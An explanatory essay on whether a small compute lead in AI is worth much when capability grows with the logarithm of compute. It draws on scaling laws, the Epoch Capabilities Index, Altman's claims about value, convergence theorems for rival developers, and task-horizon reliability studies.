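# If AI capability grows only with the logarithm of compute, how much is a small lead worth?

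## What are logarithmic returns to compute, and why might they make a small lead worth little?

In artificial intelligence, *compute* is the amount of calculation used to build or run a model. Over the past decade, a few companies have multiplied the compute behind their largest models many times over, and each multiplication by the same factor has added roughly the same amount of capability. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. These returns are called logarithmic because the logarithm turns equal multiplications into equal additions.

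The pattern matters for competition between AI developers, and between states that hope to lead in AI. A developer with twice its rival's compute should end up with only a slightly better model. People who agree on this still disagree sharply about whether a slightly better model is worth only slightly more.

### Training, inference and scaling laws

Training compute is what a developer uses to make a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and using more of it on a question allows a longer chain of reasoning before the answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two uses of the extra compute in newer "reasoning" models. Some goes into reinforcement learning, a stage of training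 that rewards correct answers, and some into longer reasoning when the model is used.

The regularity first showed up in a quantity called loss, which measures how far a model's predictions fall from the actual text. Lower is better. A scaling law relates loss L to compute C by a power:

L = A / C^α

Here A is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) write in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that α is typically between 0.05 and 0.10. Halving the loss takes 1,024 (2^10) times the resources if α is 0.1, and about a million times if α is 0.05. Even with α at 0.1, doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 7%.

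How quickly returns diminish depends on which loss one counts. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however large the model. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) count only the loss above that floor and estimate that halving it takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Succi and colleagues answer that for models of current size the floor makes up most of the loss, which brings the effective exponent back to the low range. The difference between 90 and 1,024 times the compute matters a great deal for AI's energy use but less for the value of a lead, because either figure means steeply diminishing returns.

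Returns to inference compute follow a similar curve. Developers often plot scores against inference compute on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where the points rise in a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that this axis hides the exponentially growing cost of constant progress.

### From loss to capability

To connect the loss L to something a user would notice, Fogelson and colleagues consider a question whose answer is T tokens (word fragments) long and suppose that the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L), independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is close to L × T. Since L falls as a power of compute, the logarithm of 1/error rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. On the 90-fold figure, every tenfold increase in compute removes about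 30% of the remaining errors. Tokens are not independent, so the derivation is an idealisation, but it gives a reason why each multiplication of compute by the same factor might produce an equal gain in some measure of performance.

A single benchmark, meaning a standard test scored from 0 to 100%, can show those steps only over a limited range. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top, where the 100% ceiling makes the steps smaller. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the accuracy developers can expect to reach after fine-tuning a model follows an S-curve in the logarithm of the compute used for its initial training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also reports that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute.

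The research organisation Epoch AI gets around the ceiling with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. There were 41 of them at the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assigns each model a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and looks for the values that best reproduce the observed scores through the formula

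expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The effect of a five-point gain varies by benchmark. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, moving from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

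The index measures a general tendency to do well on benchmarks, much as an IQ score measures a general tendency to do well on IQ tests. It can understate the abilities of a specialised model, and it is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning because the benchmarks are. The equal spacing of its points also depends partly on the choice of an S-shaped formula.

Compute does not enter the formula at all, which makes the next result more interesting. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, plotted their estimated capabilities against training compute and found a roughly straight line in the logarithm. To isolate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, they then measured the slope within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares a training recipe. They also estimated how fast the best available models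 were improving from year to year. Dividing one by the other gives a feel for the size of a lead:

| Compute relative to a rival | Equal steps gained (one step = tenfold compute) | Same gain in months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | about 2.5 |
| 10 times | 1 | about 8 |
| 100 times | 2 | about 17 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | about 25 |

The middle column is arithmetic, since the logarithm of 2 to base 10 is 0.30. The last column is less reliable because it rests on about a dozen Llama models, all older than the reasoning models that now lead. The slope also differs enough between model families that a doubling of compute could be worth anywhere from just under two months to three months.

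The steps are also only roughly equal. On Epoch AI's current figures, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores about 115, the 70-billion version 125 and the 405-billion version 129. The three models share a training recipe, so their compute is roughly proportional to their parameter count. The first jump in compute, nearly ninefold, added ten points. The second, nearly sixfold, added three and a half, when equal steps would have added about eight. But the uncertainty on the smallest model's score alone runs from 104 to 121, so these three scores are not enough to tell whether the steps are shrinking.

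Rivals at the frontier, the highest level of capability available at a given date, tend to be close together. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI scores them at 161.6 and 161.1, which is far inside the margin of error. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 153.9. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 is equal to six to seven months of progress. Compute explains only some of that gap, because the companies also differ in data and methods.

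### The case that a small lead is worth little

Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount, here called one step. A developer with twice the compute of its nearest rival leads by about 0.3 of a step. This lead depends only on the ratio of their compute, so if both expand a hundredfold, the leader spends a hundred times as much and is still 0.3 of a step ahead. To lead by a full step, it would have to keep outspending its rival ten to one. When the lead is only 0.3 of a step, customers can barely tell the two models apart and will not pay much extra for the better one, and a government that relies on the weaker model gives up very little.

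Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make an influential version of this argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They hold that returns diminish so strongly that even companies that scale exponentially faster than everyone else will end up with little advantage, as cheaper models catch up. They therefore want AI strategy and policy re-examined. The earlier *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) also predicts that fast-diminishing returns will shrink the leaders' advantage, except in zero-sum competition, where the reward comes only from beating an opponent.

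The weak point is the last step, from margin to value. That step requires value to be proportional to measured capability, so that each point on the index is worth the same amount of money or power. Scaling laws don't establish this, because they predict only loss. The ECI doesn't establish it either. Its zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "2% better" than a model at 147, or to conclude that it should earn 2% more. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. At that rate, a customer who cares about task length would see it roughly double with every five points.

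A logarithm grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. If the trend continues, enough compute will produce any number of steps in capability, and the ECI has no maximum score. If the leader's compute grows faster than the rival's, the ratio between them widens, and so does the capability gap, without limit. Loss and benchmark scores do have limits, so the gap between two models that are both approaching 100% must eventually close. To argue that the *value* of AI is bounded, one must therefore also show that buyers or states run out of uses for more capability. That may well be true of transcribing speech, where a perfect transcript cannot be improved, but it is much less obvious for scientific research.

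### Altman's opposing claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts the logarithm and draws the opposite conclusion. His essay of February 2025, *Three Observations*, makes three claims about the economics of AI:

- The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which dropped about 150 times between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.
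- The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

If value were proportional to intelligence, each step up in intelligence would add the same amount of value, and if it were exponential, each step would multiply value by the same factor. With super-exponential growth, the factor itself rises, so value might double with one step, triple with the next and quadruple with the one after. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. His conclusion follows if value does grow this way. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so the spending pays if each step multiplies value by ten or more, which a super-exponential curve would eventually do.

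But Altman only asserts the curve. He gives no measurement of value, no unit for it and no data on how it has changed with capability so far, and he runs a company that depends on the investment he is defending. In his main illustration, he asks the reader to imagine an AI software engineer that can handle tasks of up to a couple of days, and then a thousand or a million of them. This shows value rising with the number of copies, but the third observation is about how much more each copy would be worth if it were one step more intelligent.

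### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Knowing the value of AI would not tell a leading company what its lead is worth. Consider an invented market with two sellers, in which company A's model is three ECI points ahead of company B's. Those three points are A's *capability margin*. A receives only 40% of customers' requests, its *share of use*, because most of their work is routine and B's model is good enough for it. But A charges three times as much per request, so it collects two thirds of the money, its *share of spending*. After A pays for its data centres and for training the next model, almost nothing is left. Its *rent*, meaning the income above costs that it keeps because B cannot match its model, is close to zero.

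The same three-point margin could go with quite different revenue and profit. If B's model failed outright at the work customers valued most, A might take nearly all the spending and keep a good part of it as profit. A state could also gain a great deal of power without selling anything, by using a slightly better model to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks.

An invention can be worth an enormous amount to the world and leave its makers with a modest share of that value. Altman suggests in his essay that AI may turn out like the transistor, which came to be used in almost every part of the economy. The gains spread very widely, and people stopped thinking much about transistor companies.

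## Does slow growth in capability mean slow growth in value?

Logarithmic returns describe only how capability grows with compute. The value of a lead also depends on how value grows with capability, and that relationship could take very different forms.

### From compute to value

Write C for compute and q for capability. Logarithmic returns then mean

q = k log C

where k is a constant, so each doubling of compute adds k log 2.

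If value V is linear in capability, so that V = u + vq for some constants u and v, then every doubling of compute adds the same amount of money, vk log 2. A company with twice its rival's compute stays ahead by that amount even after both have increased their compute a thousandfold, but the lead becomes a smaller share of the total value as they grow.

Now suppose that value is exponential in capability, V = V₀e^(mq). Substituting for q gives

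V = V₀e^(mk log C) = V₀C^b, where b = mk

If value grows exponentially with capability, and capability grows with the logarithm of compute, then value is proportional to compute raised to a power b, the *value exponent*. Doubling compute multiplies value by 2^b.

Value may also level off as capability grows. If V = Vmax(1 − e^(−mq)), substitution gives Vmax(1 − C^(−mk)), so each doubling of compute closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to Vmax, or 16% if mk is 0.25. At that rate, a transcription service that already delivers 99% of its maximum possible value to customers would gain less than 0.2 percentage points from doubling its compute, and even less from the next doubling.

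In the exponential case everything depends on the size of b:

| Value exponent b | Value with 2 times the compute | Value with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to double value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.8 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 1.41 times |

In all four rows, value is convex in capability, meaning that each equal step of capability adds more value than the one before. But in the top two rows, value is still concave in compute. With b at 0.5, each step of capability roughly triples value, which looks explosive when plotted against capability. But each step also takes ten times as much compute, so value per unit of compute falls by about two thirds. Convexity in capability is therefore not enough to show that the next data centre will pay for itself.

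Even when b is below 1, a developer should expand up to a point. If compute costs p per unit and the developer keeps all the value, its profit is V₀C^b − pC, which peaks when the compute bill pC equals b times V. With b at 0.5, the developer should expand until it spends half the value on compute. With b above 1, profit has no peak, because an investment that is profitable at one size is more profitable at every larger size.

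For two rivals at a fixed compute ratio, the relative gain stays the same while the absolute gain grows with the market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. If revenue follows value and b is only 0.25, a rival with half the compute would earn 16% less, which is about $2 billion a year at the earlier figure and more than $6 billion at the later one. Real revenue also depends on much else, including brand and distribution, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate what compute earned for OpenAI.

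If value grows faster than exponentially in capability, and the multiplier for each step keeps rising without limit, value will eventually outgrow any fixed power of compute, but this may take a long time. In the earlier example, where value doubles, then triples, then quadruples, the exponent is 0.30 over the first step, 0.48 over the second and 0.60 over the third. It reaches 1 only at the ninth step, after compute has grown a billionfold. So even if Altman is right about the shape of the curve, we would still need to know how far along it the industry is.

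The usual reason for expecting exponential value is that many jobs have a threshold. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a post by the blogger "just a tourist", points out that an almost-safe self-driving system is a liability and that a trading forecast slightly below break-even loses money. The post then gives a "toy equation" in which value is proportional to compute, so b is exactly 1, but acknowledges that the equation leaves out constants, discontinuities and institutional frictions.

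A single capability threshold makes value jump once, with no change before or after. With many thresholds, value grows exponentially only if each further step of capability opens up work worth a constant multiple of all the work opened before. That might be true if the hardest problems are also the most valuable. If most of the money is in routine work that models can already do, value levels off as capability grows.

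Thresholds also make a small lead matter much more to some buyers than to others. A buyer gains from the better model only when the buyer's threshold falls between the two models. If thresholds are spread evenly and one company leads by 0.3 of a step, then for about 30% of the buyers whose thresholds lie within that step, its model is good enough and its rival's is not. The rival's model may be useless to those buyers, while everyone else can hardly tell the difference.

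### The problem of units

The claim that value is convex in capability has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale for measuring capability. Suppose an index scores three models at 1, 2 and 3, and they earn their users $10, $100 and $1,000 a day. Value is then exponential in the index. If the same models are relabeled 10, 100 and 1,000, value becomes linear in the index, though neither the models nor their ranking has changed. Anyone can stretch or compress an index in this way, and if it is meant only to rank models, no version is more correct than another.

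Altman's claim in *Three Observations* that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence also needs a scale for intelligence, and his claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources supplies one. Together, the two claims imply that value grows faster than any fixed power of resources. This result doesn't depend on a separate measure of intelligence, so someone could in principle check it against data on spending and value.

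The Epoch Capabilities Index does not settle whether slow growth in capability means slow growth in value. Epoch AI describes the index as linear in the sense that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, but equally impressive gains on benchmarks need not be worth the same amount of money. Ho and colleagues also chose their formula for its simplicity, and a different one would narrow some gaps between models and widen others while leaving their order much the same.

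The exponent b avoids the difficulty because it relates money directly to compute, and both have natural units. Estimating b requires knowing how much more value people get when a model has more compute behind it.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) comes close to measuring how value grows with compute. In its experiment, translators used models trained with different amounts of compute. They earned $10 for completing six tasks to a satisfactory standard, plus $2 for each task that received an average score of 6 or higher from three expert graders. The typical participant earned $1.18 a minute, and each tenfold increase in the model's training compute added $0.19, or 16.1%. That implies an exponent b of about 0.065, so doubling compute would raise earnings by less than 5%.

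This exponent is far below the smallest in the table, but applying it to AI in general would be a mistake. The bonus scheme paid nothing extra for a translation far above the threshold, so participants could gain from further improvement only by working faster. A person also took part in every task, and that person's speed limited the gain. Finally, the analysis fitted a constant number of cents per tenfold increase in compute, which is the linear case, so 0.065 is the exponent around the average participant and may not hold above that level.

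A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), studied consulting, data analysis and management tasks. When 11 models did the work alone, the quality of their output rose clearly with training compute. When people used models to do the work, quality did not clearly rise with compute in either of the two types of task. Their earnings per minute rose with compute, but every estimate of the increase was smaller than its standard error, so the results fit a modest gain about as well as no gain. A better model may have little effect on the finished product when a person's time or judgement limits the work.

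### Will a smaller budget catch up in the end?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues ask whether a lead in performance can last, rather than how much it is worth. They compare a developer at the frontier with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on training and never raises the budget. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, so its effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic improvement) grows about 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows about fourfold.

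Loss above the unavoidable floor falls as a power of effective compute, with an exponent of 0.155. The gap between the two developers is

ΔL = A × (meek compute)^(−0.155) − A × (frontier compute)^(−0.155)

The developers start level, so the gap first opens, but it must eventually close because both terms shrink towards zero. At these growth rates, it peaks a little over three years after the start, whatever the size of the starting budget. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, it peaks after about ten years.

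The numbers below follow from the model, with both developers' loss above the floor set to 100 at the start:

| Years since the start | Meek developer's loss | Frontier developer's loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 49 | 26 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.7 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 1.4 | about 50 |

After ten years the frontier developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, for a difference of only 10. In that sense the meek developer catches up. In the last column, however, it falls further behind, with seven times as much avoidable loss left as the frontier developer after ten years and about fifty times as much after twenty. Whether the gap is closing depends on whether one measures it as a difference or as a ratio, which is the same problem of units as before.

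Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for taking the difference in loss between models seriously. In one, an ideal observer reads text and tries to work out which of two models predicts it better. At an error rate of 5%, the observer needs on average about 2.65/ΔL tokens, where ΔL is the difference in loss in natural-logarithm units. A difference of 0.1 takes 27 tokens to detect. A difference of 0.01 is harder to detect, but the 265 tokens it takes are only a few paragraphs. A human reader would need far more than the ideal observer, but someone testing the models on specialised knowledge could manage with less, as they note.

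They also consider users who run models without training them. As inference gets cheaper, a fixed budget pays for a larger model, and a model ten times larger corresponds to roughly a hundred times the training compute. These users catch up faster and can eventually afford to run the best model. By 2025, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

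The data on training budgets are much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. The gap looked constant or even growing, but they call the result inconclusive. Their theory also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the theory still applies when models learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, both of which have become more important.

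### Converging and persistent-gap measures

The 2026 revision by Fogelson and colleagues, including all three original authors, is mainly about the choice of units. It sorts performance measures into two kinds by what happens in the long run.

Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C. It must be a smooth function that never falls as compute rises, which is a mild requirement, since a developer can always discard a model that turned out worse than the last one. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the other's by a larger factor G, with both factors above 1. P is a converging measure ("meek", in the paper's word) if

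P(G^t × C₀) − P(g^t × C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows

for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point C₀. If the difference does not vanish, P is a persistent-gap measure ("mighty"). The gap may then widen for ever or settle at some constant.

On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between a slower and a faster developer shrinks toward zero as their compute grows without limit. This is because both developers' performance gets arbitrarily close to the same ceiling, the lowest one that performance never exceeds. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to AI, so a finding that models are converging on a test scored from 0 to 100% is partly a result of how the test is scored.

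Measures without an upper limit can go either way, and the boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, take P = log C. The gap is t(log G − log g), which grows by the same amount every year. Take another logarithm and the gap becomes, in the long run,

log(log G / log g)

which is a constant. On the log log C scale, in other words, the faster developer is always about the same distance ahead. If performance rises by less and less for each unit of that distance, the gap fades to nothing, and otherwise it persists. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unlimited measure converges exactly when P(C) / log log C tends to zero, as long as the slope of P against log log C eventually moves in only one direction.

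Very few unlimited measures that anyone would care about grow as slowly as log log C, where C is compute. In base 10, log log C equals 1 when C is 10^10 and reaches 2 only when C is 10^100. In practice, it is therefore usually enough to ask whether the thing one values has an upper limit.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch of code to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one over the years. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish at an acceptable error rate. Task length has no ceiling, so this engineer will keep seeing gains from the larger model. Both engineers would rank the models in the same order but disagree about how much the difference is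 worth.

The same can happen with harm. Suppose a company tests how often its models misbehave. This frequency lies between 0 and 100%, so developers' scores converge. But expected harm is the frequency multiplied by the damage done each time. If more capable models can do more damage, expected harm may grow without limit even while the frequency falls.

### How long convergence takes

The theorem describes the distant future and gives no date. A gap between developers who start level must open before it can close, and it may stay wide for years. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised projection of success rates on software tasks, which they stress is not a forecast. The frontier follows METR's trend from GPT-4 onwards, and a meek developer with a constant budget travels the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these peaks:

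| Task length for a skilled person | Widest gap in success rate | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | about 10 percentage points | start of 2025 |
| 1 hour | about 34 points | autumn 2026 |
| 4 hours | about 47 points | start of 2028 |

The gap peaks later and grows wider on harder tasks. On four-hour tasks, it is projected to shrink to less than 10 points by 2033, but by then customers may be paying for tasks that take a month. Performance on any one task has a ceiling, but harder tasks may never run out, so a frontier developer could always have something to sell that nobody else can offer, even if competitors eventually catch up on every individual task.

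The model also assumes that everyone shares in algorithmic progress. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, the meek developer improves more slowly, but it still catches up on bounded measures as long as some progress spreads. Slower growth in spending would not change the classification in most cases either. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure that converges when compute grows exponentially also converges, but later, when compute grows as a power of time. The theorem does not cover rewards that depend on rank, because these depend on several developers' performance at once. A tiny lead can still be enough to win them.

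The frontier developer can keep multiplying its compute budget only if the revenue from that compute grows fast enough to pay for it. If revenue is bounded, or rises too slowly with compute, the developer's lead in compute may begin to shrink. Fogelson and colleagues therefore call revenue "a singularly important metric" and ask for more research on how it scales with compute, which amounts to asking for estimates of b.

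### Rivals at a fixed ratio

These theorems concern budgets that drift apart exponentially. That is a reasonable picture of a leading company and a university laboratory, but it fits two leading companies badly. If both expand at about the same rate, one may have twice the other's compute this year and still have twice as much in ten years. The results are then different:

| How performance or value depends on compute | Budgets that diverge exponentially | A fixed ratio of 2 to 1 |
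|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| log log C | Gap settles at a constant | Gap closes |
| log C | Gap widens steadily | Gap stays constant |
| C^b | Gap widens exponentially | Gap widens in absolute terms, while the ratio stays at 2^b |

With a fixed compute ratio, the boundary moves up from log log C to log C. If capability grows with log C, it sits exactly on that boundary. While the ratio lasts, *Meek Models* therefore gives no reason to expect the advantage from a two-to-one compute lead to grow, or to vanish unless what buyers want has a ceiling.

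### More copies

A company can use extra compute to run more copies of a model, as well as to improve it. With twice the inference compute, it can serve twice as many customers or run twice as many coding agents, even if the model doesn't improve. The amount of work done grows roughly in proportion to compute, without the diminishing returns that affect capability. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as an economic question beyond the scope of their paper.

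Epoch AI argues that training and inference compute together can give increasing returns, so that doubling all of a developer's compute more than doubles its output. The argument starts from two assumptions. Let f(T, I) be the useful output from training compute T and inference compute I.

- Running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, so f is proportional to I.
- A developer can trade training compute against inference compute. If it divides T by some factor x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c.

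Developers can make this trade in several ways. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, which uses more compute at the start and less for each answer. Or they can train less and let the model reason for longer, or have it generate many answers and pick the best. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, a developer that uses ten times the training compute needs only a tenth of the inference compute.

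Together the assumptions imply that output is proportional to

I × T^c

Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or four when c is 1. In that case, a developer that doubles inference compute alone can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If it then doubles training compute as well, each copy uses its compute twice as efficiently and output doubles again. A company can't do the same with human workers, because it has to train every new employee, whereas a developer trains a model once and can run as many copies as its chips allow.

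If each unit of output kept the same value, the exponent for total compute would be 1 + c, or about 2. This is the bottom row of the first table and about thirty times the figure from the translation experiment. Epoch AI's c measures how much inference compute a better-trained model saves, whereas the scarce input in the translation experiment was the translator's time. Saving inference compute does little for someone who already gets an answer within seconds. An exponent near 2 is more plausible for work that models do from start to finish, where compute is the main cost and there is always more of the work to do.

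Epoch AI notes that the trade between training and inference usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, no number of extra copies can make up for a model that is too weak for the task. The argument still holds as long as training and inference grow roughly in step. But every product needs some minimum amount of computation, and past some level of training a model gets no better at a given job. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns only for "some number of doublings."

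More output also pushes prices down, so revenue grows more slowly than output. Suppose customers buy 2% more for every 1% fall in price. If a whole industry doubles its compute and quadruples its output, the price halves and revenue only doubles, which brings b back to 1. If customers buy just 1% more for each 1% fall, revenue doesn't grow at all. Lower prices matter less when comparing two companies that sell the same kind of output. With c at 1, a company with twice its rival's compute produces four times as much, and since both sell at the same price, it collects four times the revenue however far that price has fallen.

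## Why can a small gain in reliability make much longer tasks possible?

A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step can finish much longer jobs, so a gain that looks negligible on a test might be valuable to a customer.

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate, its *task horizon*:

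n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, while raising it from 90% to 90.5% lengthens the horizon by only about 6%. When errors are rare, ln p is close to minus the error rate, so the horizon at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, even when the error rate is already low.

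Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions make progress look slower than it is. For the horizon to double four times, from one step to 16, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 points for the first to 4 for the last.

### What happens on long tasks

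The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step. To test models on long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is an error in carrying out the steps.

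Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. They did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

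To find out why accuracy fell during a run, they rewrote the record of earlier answers that a model sees before each new turn. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a run of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models handled long text better but were just as prone to self-conditioning. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

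Reasoning also made a large difference when models received many words at once. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points corresponds to a fivefold difference in length. These 2025 models also differed in training methods and in how long they reasoned, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gap was due to compute.

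In later experiments, performance also dropped as tasks got longer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same sizes of Qwen3 and inserted blocks of extra text during a task. The extra text hurt the model's ability to keep a counter up to date far more than its work on the current step. This fits a finding by Sinha and colleagues, whose models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs and made mistakes mainly when they had to keep a running total.

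In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model completed 19 of 20 four-step tasks but only 4 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, it would have completed about 16 of the longer tasks. Its input text was only slightly longer, so the extra text alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But this was one small model trained on four-step tasks, and it may have learned to do only short ones.

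Much stronger models still have the problem. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working three-dimensional worlds. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score after 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The drop was much smaller when the model ran inside Codex CLI, a *harness* (software that gives a model tools and a way to manage its work).

If accuracy falls as a task goes on, a gain in reliability lengthens the tasks a model can complete by less. For example, halving the error rate lengthens the horizon by only 41% if the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. Mistakes may also cluster in certain tasks. A model with 99% average accuracy might make all its mistakes on a tenth of its tasks. It would then complete about 90% of 69-step tasks, where the formula predicts 50%. But its failures would depend on the kind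 of task rather than the length, so making slightly fewer mistakes per step would help little.

### How much length does extra compute buy?

A small percentage reduction in errors lengthens the horizon by about the same percentage, but a developer needs more compute to achieve it. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. If so, the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.154, so doubling compute would lengthen it by 11%, and ten times the compute would lengthen it by 43%.

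So if one developer's model can complete 69-step tasks half the time, a rival with twice the compute can complete 77-step tasks half the time. The weaker model would complete those 77-step tasks 46% of the time. Compounding over many steps makes a tiny difference in accuracy visible in task length, but on these figures a small compute lead still doesn't give a large advantage.

Measured task horizons suggest a stronger effect. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single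 steps.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how this horizon varies with training compute. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so that the training method stayed largely the same. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.454. The table compares this slope with the theoretical figures, including the upper end of Succi and colleagues' range of loss exponents.

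| Basis for the estimate | Horizon with 2 times the compute | Horizon with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exponent of 0.10 | 1.07 times | 1.26 times | 1,024 times |
| 90 times the compute to halve errors | 1.11 times | 1.43 times | 90 times |
| Fit by Whitfill and colleagues | 1.37 times | 2.8 times | 4.6 times |

The Llama scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index imply a figure similar to the one in the last row. They rose by about 14 points over a fiftyfold increase in compute. If a five-point gain doubles the horizon, doubling compute lengthens it by about 40%. The two estimates are not independent, though, because Whitfill and colleagues used the same Llama models.

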